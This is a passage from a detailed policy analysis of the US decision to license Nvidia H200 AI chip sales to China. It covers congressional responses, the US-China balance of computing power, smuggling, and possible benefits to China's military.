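Members of Congress had been writing to the Commerce Department since the week of Trump's announcement. The House Select Committee on China (2025) published a letter that its chair, Moolenaar, sent to Lutnick on 12 December. He was responding to a Bloomberg report that Huawei's progress had helped persuade the White House to allow the sales. Officials had reportedly found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Blackwell chips.

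Moolenaar accepted that Huawei's system was faster, but noted that it needed more than five times as many chips (384 against 72). He argued that a country's total computing power mattered, and that China was far behind on that measure. He added that the key parts of Huawei's flagship chip, the 910C, had come from Taiwan and South Korea. Now that the government had acted against the illegal supply from Taiwan, he said, it was "far from clear" that China could make the chip in large numbers.

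This helps explain why the committee's statements that week seemed to conflict. On 9 December it posted that the H200 had 32% more processing power than China's best chip, according to California Insider's *Senators Oppose Trump's Greenlight of Nvidia H200 Chips to China*. Three days later, Moolenaar described the H200 as "generations beyond" China's domestic capabilities. Both statements can be true if China's best chip, evidently the 910C, depended on foreign factories. Moolenaar asked for a briefing by 15 January on the evidence behind the decision but did not ask Lutnick to reverse it.

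Seven Democratic senators, led by Elizabeth Warren, also wrote to Lutnick on 12 December. They asked twelve questions, including how many chips the government would approve, whether Lutnick would license sales to DeepSeek, and what position each department had taken before Trump decided (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). They also raised "the appearance of corruption", citing press reports that Huang had lobbied Trump personally and that a donation had gone to Trump's White House ballroom. They offered no evidence that the donation had changed the decision.

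On 22 December Warren and Meeks used their power under ECRA, the 2018 export control law, to ask Kessler, the head of BIS, to provide the information behind the decision by 12 January, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025). The law requires the Commerce Department to hand over licensing information when the chairman or the senior minority member of the relevant committee asks for it, so the two Democrats did not need Republican support. They also asked for a briefing before BIS approved any licence and notice of each approval within 48 hours, Reuters reports. By mid-March they had reviewed the first H200 licence. They said it showed the risks of the policy, but disclosure rules kept them from giving details, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top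 Democrats* (2026).

Amo and Meeks wrote to Lutnick on 12 January, the day before BIS announced the rule. They argued that the government's 25% share was probably illegal, because ECRA forbids fees for export licences, and that it gave officials a reason to approve too many chips (Office of Rep. Gabe Amo, 2026). They asked what analysis the Commerce Department had done, whether it had consulted the Defense Department and intelligence agencies, and how it would keep the chips from the Chinese military. The rule partly addressed the last question but did not include the analysis behind the decision.

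These Democratic letters all cite the smuggling case that Meeks raised at the hearing. The Justice Department announced the case on 8 December, hours before Trump approved the H200, and called the chips "integral to modern military applications". The timing was embarrassing for the administration, but prosecutors were explaining why a crime was serious. They had not assessed the effects of licensed sales to screened customers.

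### What the critics wanted

The critics agreed that the sales were risky but asked for quite different things.

| Demand | Who made it | What it would mean for H200 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the approval | Pottinger | Sales stop, but a president could allow them again |
| Ban the sales by law | Meeks, in a bill; Pottinger, in general terms | Sales stop until Congress changes the law |
| Give Congress a review | Mast and Cass | Sales go ahead unless Congress blocks them |
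| Tighten the conditions | Moolenaar, in January | Sales go ahead on stricter terms, or stop if exporters cannot meet them |
| Explain the decision | Moolenaar, in December; Warren and Meeks; Amo and Meeks | No direct effect |

The proposals differ most in practice over whether to ban sales or let Congress review them. Meeks introduced a bill to forbid licences for advanced AI chips to countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Mast's bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would leave licensing in place and give Congress 30 days to block a sale by majority votes in both chambers, according to Particle's *Democrats Challenge Trump's Approval of Nvidia H200 Sales to China*. Supporters of the sales would need a majority to overturn a ban, whereas under a review opponents would need one each time they wanted to stop a licence.

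Mast's bill is also broader because it would cover chips at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Congress could therefore also review sales of chips weaker than the H200.

Some critics made more than one of these demands. Meeks wanted a ban but also asked for documents, which could help him argue for one. Moolenaar asked for an explanation in December, then for tighter rules in January, after the terms were public. MeriTalk reports that in a letter of 28 January he asked Lutnick to clarify the H200 restrictions so that they would reliably keep out prohibited users, and to write rules on the cybersecurity risks of Chinese AI models.

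### How Republicans spared the president

Republican critics mostly avoided blaming Trump. In his opening remarks, Mast mentioned Trump once, to credit him with restricting China's access to chipmaking tools in 2019, and did not mention the H200 approval. Pottinger said Trump wanted to win the AI race but "may not be aware" of how much damage the decision would do. He blamed the "faulty arguments" that others had made to the administration. He suggested that members contact Trump, saying that in his experience Trump welcomed different views.

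Moolenaar's December letter credited Trump with the controls that had secured America's lead and promised to help advance his "vision for enduring U.S. AI dominance" before expressing "serious concerns" about the sales. This gave Trump too much credit, because BIS first limited exports of AI chips to China, and then tightened the limits, under Biden. Leaving this out helped Republicans present the H200 approval as a departure from Trump's own policy.

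Republican senators had also used praise that autumn to put on record the policy they wanted Trump to keep. After he decided not to allow sales of Blackwell chips to China, a group including Pete Ricketts and Tom Cotton applauded his "foresight and wisdom" in a letter, Nellis reports.

Republicans were less happy in private. One source told the news outlet Axios that they had not heard any support in the House for the administration's policy (*GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam*), but McCormick's enthusiasm shows there was some. Axios also reports that the Foreign Affairs Committee was presenting Mast's bill as a way for the White House to make sure sales took account of national security, though its main effect would be to let Congress overrule the White House.

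Jefferson Shreve, a Republican, and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, proposed a smaller bill under which BIS would hire 25 technical experts. Shreve had not criticised the chip sales, and his spokesperson said the bill would give the administration the staff it needed to make informed decisions. Kamlager-Dove said BIS needed the experts because it had lost so many over the past year.

Democrats had little reason to be as careful. The day after Trump's announcement, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the administration's export policy "haphazard and transactional" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner's Statement on Trump's Greenlighting of Nvidia H200 Chips to China*, 2025). But Republicans who wanted to change the policy needed Trump's support, because he could reverse it himself and a bill would normally require his signature. Moolenaar was still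 careful in June 2026, when the administration blocked sales of controlled chips to Chinese companies outside mainland China. He said it was "right to close this loophole" and promoted his own bill for a clearer export standard (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

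## Would H200 sales erode the American lead in AI?

The critics' argument rests on four premises:

1. Computing power largely decides which country leads in AI.
2. China cannot make enough good AI chips.
3. H200 sales would be large enough to change that.
4. China would gain more from the sales than the United States would.

Good evidence shows that computing power matters and that China is short of it. The argument that H200 sales would erode the American lead is most open to challenge on the size of the sales. If Nvidia sold as many H200s as the January rule allows, it would roughly double the computing power that China adds in a year, but a few tens of thousands would barely change the national totals.

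### How much computing power matters

Pottinger told the House committee that China was doing well in engineers, data, electricity and apps, and that access to the best chips was America's "ace card". McGuire, a former US official, thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in everything AI needs except computing power.

Developers use chips for much more than training the final version of a model. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, such as work on new model designs and training methods. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic says such experiments are essential before a company commits to a long and costly training run. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing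 the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A company with more chips can test more ideas and serve more customers. Carnegie argues that this advantage compounds, because better products bring in revenue that pays for more research.

Chinese developers have said much the same. Pottinger told the committee that Tang Jie, chief scientist of the developer Zhipu AI, said at the Tsinghua University meeting in January that the gap with America might even be widening. McGuire reports that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper in December 2025.

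More computing power doesn't guarantee a better model, though. Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which Transformer describes as smaller. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), by the research organisation RAND, predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, even though the United States owned far more chips. RAND expected those chips to matter more for using AI across the economy. A "lead in AI" can mean having the best model or being able to run good models for many users, and computing power is a better guide to the second than to the first.

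### Nvidia against Huawei

As evidence of China's chip shortage, critics most often cite McGuire's comparison of Nvidia with Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Using the specifications that both companies published in 2025 for their current and planned products, he compared the best chip from each by total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia's was about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Under Huawei's plans, its 2026 chips, the Ascend 950 series, would have a lower TPP than the Ascend 910C it already sold. McGuire, like Moolenaar, suspected that SMIC, Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, could not make the 910C in quantity.

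The factor of five counts Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic, which the 910C does not support. The Institute for Progress estimates that the H200 has about 32% more processing power than the 910C, which means the 910C does about 1,500 trillion operations a second at 8 bits. Nvidia's B300 does 4,500 trillion, three times as many. McGuire writes that counting 4-bit support would widen the American lead, but the factor of five already includes it. The 910C does perform worse than its specifications suggest. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found it 60% as good as an H100, although its total processing performance is about three quarters of the H100's.

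McGuire then compared the two companies' total output, using two sets of assumptions for Huawei because public estimates varied widely.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei chips, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

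Huawei's share falls even as its output grows fivefold, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. McGuire left out other chipmakers, so his comparison probably understates the American lead. He estimates that Google's chips provided about a third as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, while those of Cambricon, a Chinese rival to Huawei, would have provided about an eighth as much as Huawei's if Cambricon had made 300,000 chips.

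### What Huawei made in 2026

McGuire's high case, which he called "very aggressive", turned out to be close to the truth. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, updated in September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. McGuire's conclusion still holds, since Epoch puts Huawei's computing power for 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

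Epoch measures output in "H100 equivalents", dividing the total TPP of the chips by that of one H100. An H200 counts as one because it has the same processor as the H100. Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to 880,000 H100 equivalents and Nvidia's 5.9 million come to 23 million, or 26 times as many. TPP overstates the performance of Nvidia's newest chips, for the reason given above. But if all 5.9 million were B300s and only their 8-bit performance were counted, they would still come to about 13 million H100 equivalents, or 15 times Huawei's output.

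The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's chip output. Epoch estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower, more plentiful kind of memory instead. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled, and only 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

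People on both sides in Washington had misjudged how many AI chips China would make. White House officials expected Huawei to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to the press report that Moolenaar quoted in his December letter. That is several times what Epoch now estimates. Think tanks' estimates were too low. The Institute for Progress wrote that a million H200s would be about four times China's output for the year, which implies Chinese output of only 250,000 H200 equivalents, and CNAS put it at 390,000. Epoch's figure for Huawei alone is more than twice as high as either. Huawei's switch to slower memory probably explains part of the difference.

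The gap between Chinese and American chips is also smaller in some uses than the gap in TPP. Epoch assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's new chip with faster memory, and about $40,000 for a B300. The B300 has twice the memory bandwidth, which matters most for inference, so a buyer gets about the same bandwidth per dollar from either chip.

Training is harder on Huawei's chips, largely because its software is less mature. Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand. But the Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If Meituan is right, Chinese chips are good enough for serious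 training, and China's main problem is that it has too few of them.

### How many H200s would matter

Carnegie wrote in December 2025 that the most important question was whether America sold China a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. The most alarming forecasts assumed several million. McGuire assumed that Nvidia would sell three million in 2026, about 9% of its total output of computing power. China would then acquire more computing power that year than it could otherwise make in a year until 2028 or 2029. If four Chinese companies split the chips equally, each would get 750,000, nearly three times the capacity of the largest data centre at the time, which had the equivalent of 275,000 H200s.

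The Institute for Progress estimated that, with no sales and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. Unlimited sales would cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on how much China bought and whether American developers learned to use 4-bit arithmetic.

McGuire and the institute made these forecasts before the January rule capped sales at somewhere under a million chips. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* takes the cap to be 890,000 and calculates that sales at that level would raise China's processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline, which implies a baseline of about 350,000 H200 equivalents. The same sales would add about 100% to Huawei's output as Epoch later estimated it. That would be a big gain for China, but the United States would still be far ahead, with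 Nvidia's advantage falling from 26 to 1 over Huawei alone to about 13 to 1 over Huawei and the imported H200s together.

The increase looks smaller relative to the chips China already has. Epoch's figures imply that China had about two million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Buying 880,000 H200s would add about 44% to that stock, and buying 150,000 would add less than 8%.

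The Foundation for Defense of Democracies argued in July 2026 that even limited sales were a serious risk, because the H200 is so much better than anything Chinese companies make. Kessler had just told Congress that there had been "very few shipments". A few thousand H200s could help a laboratory that was short of chips for training, but they would hardly change the balance between the two countries.

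Buyers can make up for using older chips by buying more of them, which also weakens Kratsios's defence that what counts is who has the most advanced chips. The Institute for Progress calculates that a Chinese developer could match the training speed of a B300 cluster with H200s for about 50% more. It would need 2.25 times as many servers. Each H200 server is cheaper, so the servers would cost only about 23% more, but the networking would cost 2.25 times as much and the electricity about 1.5 times as much. China's government could subsidise the difference. If American developers learn to train large models at 4-bit precision, however, an H200 cluster would deliver only about a fifth as much training per dollar as a B300 cluster.

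A fixed batch of H200s also loses importance quickly. IAPS calculated that 280,000 of them would have matched the capacity of Colossus 2, a giant data centre in Tennessee, in March 2026. In November Epoch estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 81,000 H100 equivalents, 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. That puts Colossus 2 at nearly 1.2 million H100 equivalents, about four times the March figure. Unless the advantage from having more chips compounds, as Carnegie argues, China would have to keep buying just to hold its position.

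### A worked example

The arithmetic of a training run gives a more concrete idea of what the chips could do. An H200 can carry out about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they reach 40% of that peak. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one chip then completes

0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations.

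The table applies this to 150,000 and 880,000 H200s. Two Chinese companies could buy 150,000 under the limit of 75,000 each that US officials discussed, and 880,000 is close to IAPS's estimate of the cap. For comparison, the table applies the same assumptions to Epoch's estimates of the computing power American developers were using in December 2025.

| | Operations |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, training run (speculative estimate) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
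| Grok 4, training run | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 150,000 H200s for 90 days | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 880,000 H200s for 90 days | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
| OpenAI's computing power for 90 days (1.74 million H100 equivalents) | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Five leading American developers' computing power for 90 days (6.1 million) | 1.9 × 10²⁸ |

Grok 4's training run is the largest that Epoch AI lists, and 150,000 H200s could almost repeat it in three months. With 880,000, Chinese developers could do more than five such runs in that time. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and Epoch finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If growth continued at that rate, the largest run at the end of 2026 would take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly twice what 880,000 chips could do in 90 days. Nobody outside the companies knows whether it has, because developers rarely publish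 these figures.

The sum overstates what any one Chinese developer could do. Several companies would share the chips, and a buyer limited to 75,000 could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations, less than half the number used to train Grok 4. Each company would also need some of its chips for experiments and serving customers. Based on the Institute for Progress's figure for an H200 server, all 880,000 chips would draw about 1.1 gigawatts, so housing them together would require one of the largest data centres in the world.

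The calculation also leaves out several things that would help China. Chinese developers could add the H200s to chips they already own. They could train at 8 bits, which doubles the chip's peak speed, or let a run last longer than 90 days. The calculation doesn't cover inference either, where the H200's fast memory is most useful. IAPS estimates that DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s, about as many users as OpenAI reported.

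### What the United States gets in return

The main economic argument for selling is that the revenue helps Nvidia stay ahead. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, made this argument in May 2025, when the government was blocking sales of the H20. It argued that the American market alone was too small to support a leading chip company, which needs worldwide sales to pay for its next generation of products. Nvidia had just reported a $5.5 billion loss from the restrictions.

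That argument was weaker in 2026 because American demand had grown. At $27,000 each, 880,000 H200s would bring in about $24 billion. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle alone planned to invest almost $700 billion during the year, mostly in AI infrastructure. Nvidia had plenty of customers but too little production capacity. ITIF's argument could become stronger again once supply catches up with demand, which TSMC's chief executive did not expect before 2027.

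CNAS argues that during the shortage, every chip Nvidia exports to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. The Institute for Progress had found strong evidence of this for newly made H200s but only weak evidence for those already in stock. CNAS slightly strengthens the case for those in stock by finding that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than several years earlier, so chips of that generation were evidently still in demand.

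McGuire also expects H200 sales to help Chinese companies compete with American ones in cloud computing. He found no large cluster of AI chips outside China in a data centre that a Chinese company owned and ran, and American cloud companies were investing seven times as much as their Chinese rivals. The January rule kept H200s inside China, but McGuire argues that Chinese companies with plenty of Nvidia chips at home could export Huawei's. Given Epoch's low estimate of Huawei's output, such exports would require a very large volume of H200 sales.

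### Other ways to narrow the gap

H200 sales look less decisive because Chinese developers have other ways to catch up, such as using better algorithms to get more out of each chip. But American companies can adopt the same improvements, especially when Chinese developers publish their models, and CNAS notes that greater efficiency has so far not reduced total demand for computing power.

They can also use smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number in two ways. The first counts chips that indictments and press investigations found had gone missing on the way to their buyers, then scales up the total by assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each one sells. The two methods give about 530,000 and 700,000 H100 equivalents, respectively, by the end of 2025. Epoch's combined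 estimate is 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of all the computing power in China.

About 480,000 of those arrived in 2025, three times as much computing power as 150,000 H200s would provide. Supporters of the sales can argue that so many chips are smuggled past the controls that licensed exports would change little, and critics can answer that legal chips would add to the smuggled ones. Both are partly right, because a company that can buy H200s openly has less reason to pay a smuggler's markup, but roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which it still could not buy legally.

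The computing power that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres is harder to measure, and Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for a scheme to identify cloud companies' customers, so that the government could see how Chinese companies use computing power. A developer that can rent Blackwells abroad gains less from buying H200s, although Washington could cut off access to the rented chips but could not take back the H200s.

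In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, which takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. In November 2026 Reuters reported that one US official saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official was right, keeping H200s out of China would not stop the main way Chinese developers have been catching up. But distillation still needs chips, and a developer that depends on it has to wait for someone else to build the better model first.

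### Why both sides can cite the gap between models

By December 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the best publicly available American ones. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, trailed by about three months on general benchmarks. In October Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best model with downloadable weights. GLM-5.3 was developed by Zhipu, whose chief scientist had worried in January that the gap was widening. Both figures cover only released models, and American developers have stronger models that they have not released.

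A three-month gap is small for a country with so few chips. At fivefold growth a year, the computing power used in leading training runs grows only about 1.5-fold in three months, while Nvidia's output in 2026 was 26 times Huawei's. Chinese developers must therefore be making up most of the difference in other ways. Supporters of the sales can conclude that withholding chips does little to hold Chinese models back and America gives up the revenue for nothing.

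Critics can use the same growth rate to argue the opposite. A Chinese developer that doubled its training compute would make up about five months of growth in the size of leading runs, which is more than the whole gap. In practice it would gain less, because the leaders also improve their methods. But the smaller the gap, the more a modest number of extra chips could affect who is ahead.

Critics can also argue, as RAND did in 2025, that the gap between models is the wrong measure. Epoch estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, and that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A shortage of chips only partly explains this low revenue, because Chinese companies give many of their models away. Still, the American lead is far larger in chips and revenue than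 in model quality, and large H200 sales would most directly reduce the lead in chips.

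## Would the chips strengthen China's military?

Even small sales could help China's military, because a weapons laboratory can do useful work with a few dozen chips. Pottinger told the House committee that H200s would "supercharge" China's military modernisation by improving its nuclear and biological weapons, cyber and electronic warfare, drones, precision strikes, surveillance, space operations, command networks and training simulations.

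Good evidence shows that China's military seeks American chips and wants to use AI models trained on them. Nobody has shown how much these efforts have strengthened the military, or how much licensed H200s would add to the chips it can already buy at home, rent or get through smugglers.

Pottinger's claim covers three ways in which the chips could help, and each needs different evidence:

- **Direct use.** The armed forces, or laboratories that work for them, buy or rent H200s. Critics need to show that these users want the chips and that licensed sales would make them easier to get.
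- **Civilian models.** A company trains an AI model on H200s and the military uses the model. Critics need to show that the military uses such models, and that more chips would improve them in ways that matter to it.
- **General strength.** More computing power makes China richer and better at science, and its military benefits along with everyone else. Critics need to show that the effect is large, which also requires large sales.

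### Direct use

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes many of its purchasing notices. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, examined 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). More than 540 name a particular AI chip. Nvidia's A100, which BIS barred from China in October 2022, appears most often, in 177 records. Some of those predate the ban, but WireScreen found that requests for each generation of Nvidia chip continued after BIS restricted it.

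The buyers came from nearly every branch of the armed forces and included units that simulate nuclear explosions, carry out cyberattacks and plan war games, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). John Costello, who wrote WireScreen's study, told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping China's military. This overstates the evidence, because the records include suppliers' agreements to deliver chips but not the deliveries themselves. Many of the chips probably did arrive, since Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before announcing the winner (Baptista, *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, 2026).

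Costello found that the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research institute, had more trouble getting chips after the export controls of 2022 and 2023 and had to readvertise some orders in another form. He estimated that the military took about a year to adapt. The controls evidently slowed the military's purchases but did not stop them.

Reuters' *Nvidia H200 AI Chips Impact Chinese University Recruitment of Top Talent* found that dozens of Chinese universities and research institutes had bought or tried to buy H200s, including a PLA medical university that advertised for eight in August 2025, months before Trump approved the sales. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001, bought two H200s for its management school. It paid about $61,500 each, more than twice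 the price reportedly offered to Chinese buyers for licensed H200s.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, a paper by McFaul and Bresnick of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Most of the requests with published details are small.

| Buyer | Chips | Purpose | Source |
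|---|---|---|---|
| PLA cyber unit in Beijing, January 2024 | Four servers with A100s | Work that included password cracking | The New York Times |
| PLA research laboratory, May 2025 | 16 H100s | Modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics | McFaul and Bresnick |
| PLA Air Force Medical University, August 2025 | 8 H200s | Medical AI and biosurveillance | Reuters |
| Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school, January 2026 | Rented servers with 8 H200s each | Fine-tuning and training AI models | Baptista |
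| Another institute at the same university, April 2026 | At least 24 rented A100s | Structural and fluid-dynamics simulations | Baptista |

The H200s that the cybersecurity school rented in January cannot have come from sales under the new rule, because Nvidia had not yet made any such sales. The origin of the two that the university bought in October is unknown. The records therefore show that military-linked buyers could get H200s without the approval. Supporters of the sales can argue that the approval changes little for such buyers, while critics can argue that once H200s are common in China, resellers will find them more easily and charge less.

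Renting is probably the easiest way for the Chinese military to use licensed H200s. WireScreen found that the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force had agreed to buy about $2.8 million of computing time from Paratera, a commercial provider. In a rental, the chips stay in a civilian data centre and the military sends its jobs over a network, so customs officers have no shipment to stop. The January rule forbids such access to licensed chips, but BIS depends largely on the Chinese owner to enforce the ban.

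A Chinese seller that looks entirely commercial to an American exporter may also have military customers. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 of the more than 120 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations blacklisted for military ties, though not all of the deals included Nvidia products.

### The smuggling case of December 2025

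On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into the smuggling of H100s and H200s to China. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October. Hsu and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of the chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors also charged two other men, alleging that people working for one of the two replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company and that the shipping papers described the chips as generic computer parts, according to *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas.

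Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in charge, called the chips "integral to modern military applications". In their January letter, Amo and Meeks argued that the Justice Department had made the national security case for keeping H200s out of China hours before Trump approved the sales (Office of Rep. Gabe Amo, *Amo, Meeks Challenge Trump, Secretary Lutnick Plan to Sell Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

After Ganjei's statement, the administration could hardly argue that the H200 had no military value. But it defended the sales by arguing that BIS could choose who received the chips, which BIS cannot do when they are smuggled. The Justice Department also said that the chips had both civilian and military uses, and it named no military buyer in its announcement. At $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy a little over 5,000 chips, less than 1% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers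 had brought into China by the end of 2025. The smuggling case is good evidence of Chinese demand for H200s, but the procurement records are much better evidence of military demand.

### Models built by civilian companies

The PLA can benefit from H200s without having its own. McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial companies, rather than the government, develop China's most capable models. They found PLA requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province requested a cyber training system that worked with DeepSeek and offered "intelligent attack" functions. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. A third, in August 2025, covered translation, document writing and the analysis of flight paths.

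DeepSeek is the closest precedent for what critics fear from H200 sales. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026), DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s, which are as fast as the H200, and Nvidia's engineers helped through what the company called "co-design" of algorithms and hardware. PLA units then asked for DeepSeek's models by name, and the military did not have to buy or divert any chips.

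The precedent does not show how much the PLA gained. The laboratory that wanted 16 H100s planned to use them with DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B, models small enough to run on a single H200. China already has models that can translate and draft documents, so better ones would add little to that work. Better models could matter more in cyber operations, where one flaw that a weaker model misses may be enough to break into a network. If H200s helped Chinese developers match the cyber capabilities of American models, PLA hackers would benefit too.

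*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 PLA requests for AI-related goods and services from 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted AI to detect ships and submarines, counter American space systems and help officers make decisions. It requested one system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests the PLA was running trials. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems and could not tell which projects had produced anything the military adopted.

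They nevertheless conclude that looser export controls would make it easier for the PLA to develop military AI. This is probably right, but the requests can't be used to measure how much easier it would be. Bresnick has also said that the wide range of technologies the PLA buys from civilian suppliers shows America's "limited ability" to constrain China's military modernisation, according to CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*.

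### Military-civil fusion

China encourages this kind of borrowing through a national strategy called military-civil fusion, which aims to remove barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. Chinese state media have called chips the "main battlefield" of the strategy, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024). Probasco and colleagues write that China's big state defence companies have struggled to develop the AI the military wants, so the PLA increasingly looks to commercial suppliers.

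China's military-civil fusion policy makes it easier for the PLA to use civilian technology, but it does not mean that every Chinese technology company works for the military. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* studied 2,857 notices of AI contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won more than one. State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties were still the leading recipients.

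The US Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies is also weaker evidence than its name suggests. The list, which Congress ordered in 2021, covers companies that contribute to China's defence industry as well as those the military controls. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the electric car maker BYD, among others, bringing the total to 188. According to ABC News' *Pentagon adds tech giant Alibaba, electric car maker BYD to Chinese military* (2026), the Pentagon said Alibaba supported the defence industry because it was affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and cited the same ministry for Baidu and BYD. Alibaba and Baidu strongly rejected the label, according to *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026).

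An affiliation with a ministry that runs industrial policy does not show that Alibaba has given the PLA computing power or built anything for it. The PLA requests that name Alibaba's models are more direct evidence of military interest, although the military can download many of those models without the company's help. A company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies cannot win US defence contracts, but it can still do business in the United States and buy H200s under licence.

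### General strength

The broadest version of the argument is that American chips would strengthen China's military even if it never used them or a model trained on them. Pottinger called AI "the pivotal technology" that would determine who led in almost every other technology, military and commercial. Finer told the same hearing that China could make only about 1% to 3% as much computing power as America and its partners, and that he saw no good reason to let it fill the gap, MeriTalk reports.

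If this argument is right, the rule's ban on military use offers little protection, since a richer and more inventive China can build a stronger military without breaking any licence. But the same reasoning applies to almost any export that makes Chinese companies more productive, including airliners and business software. Pottinger answers that AI is special because it speeds up work on other technologies.

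Even if he is right, sales would have to come near the rule's cap to speed up much Chinese research. Research and economic growth also take years to lead to new weapons, and by then the H200 will be an old chip.

### Nvidia's reply

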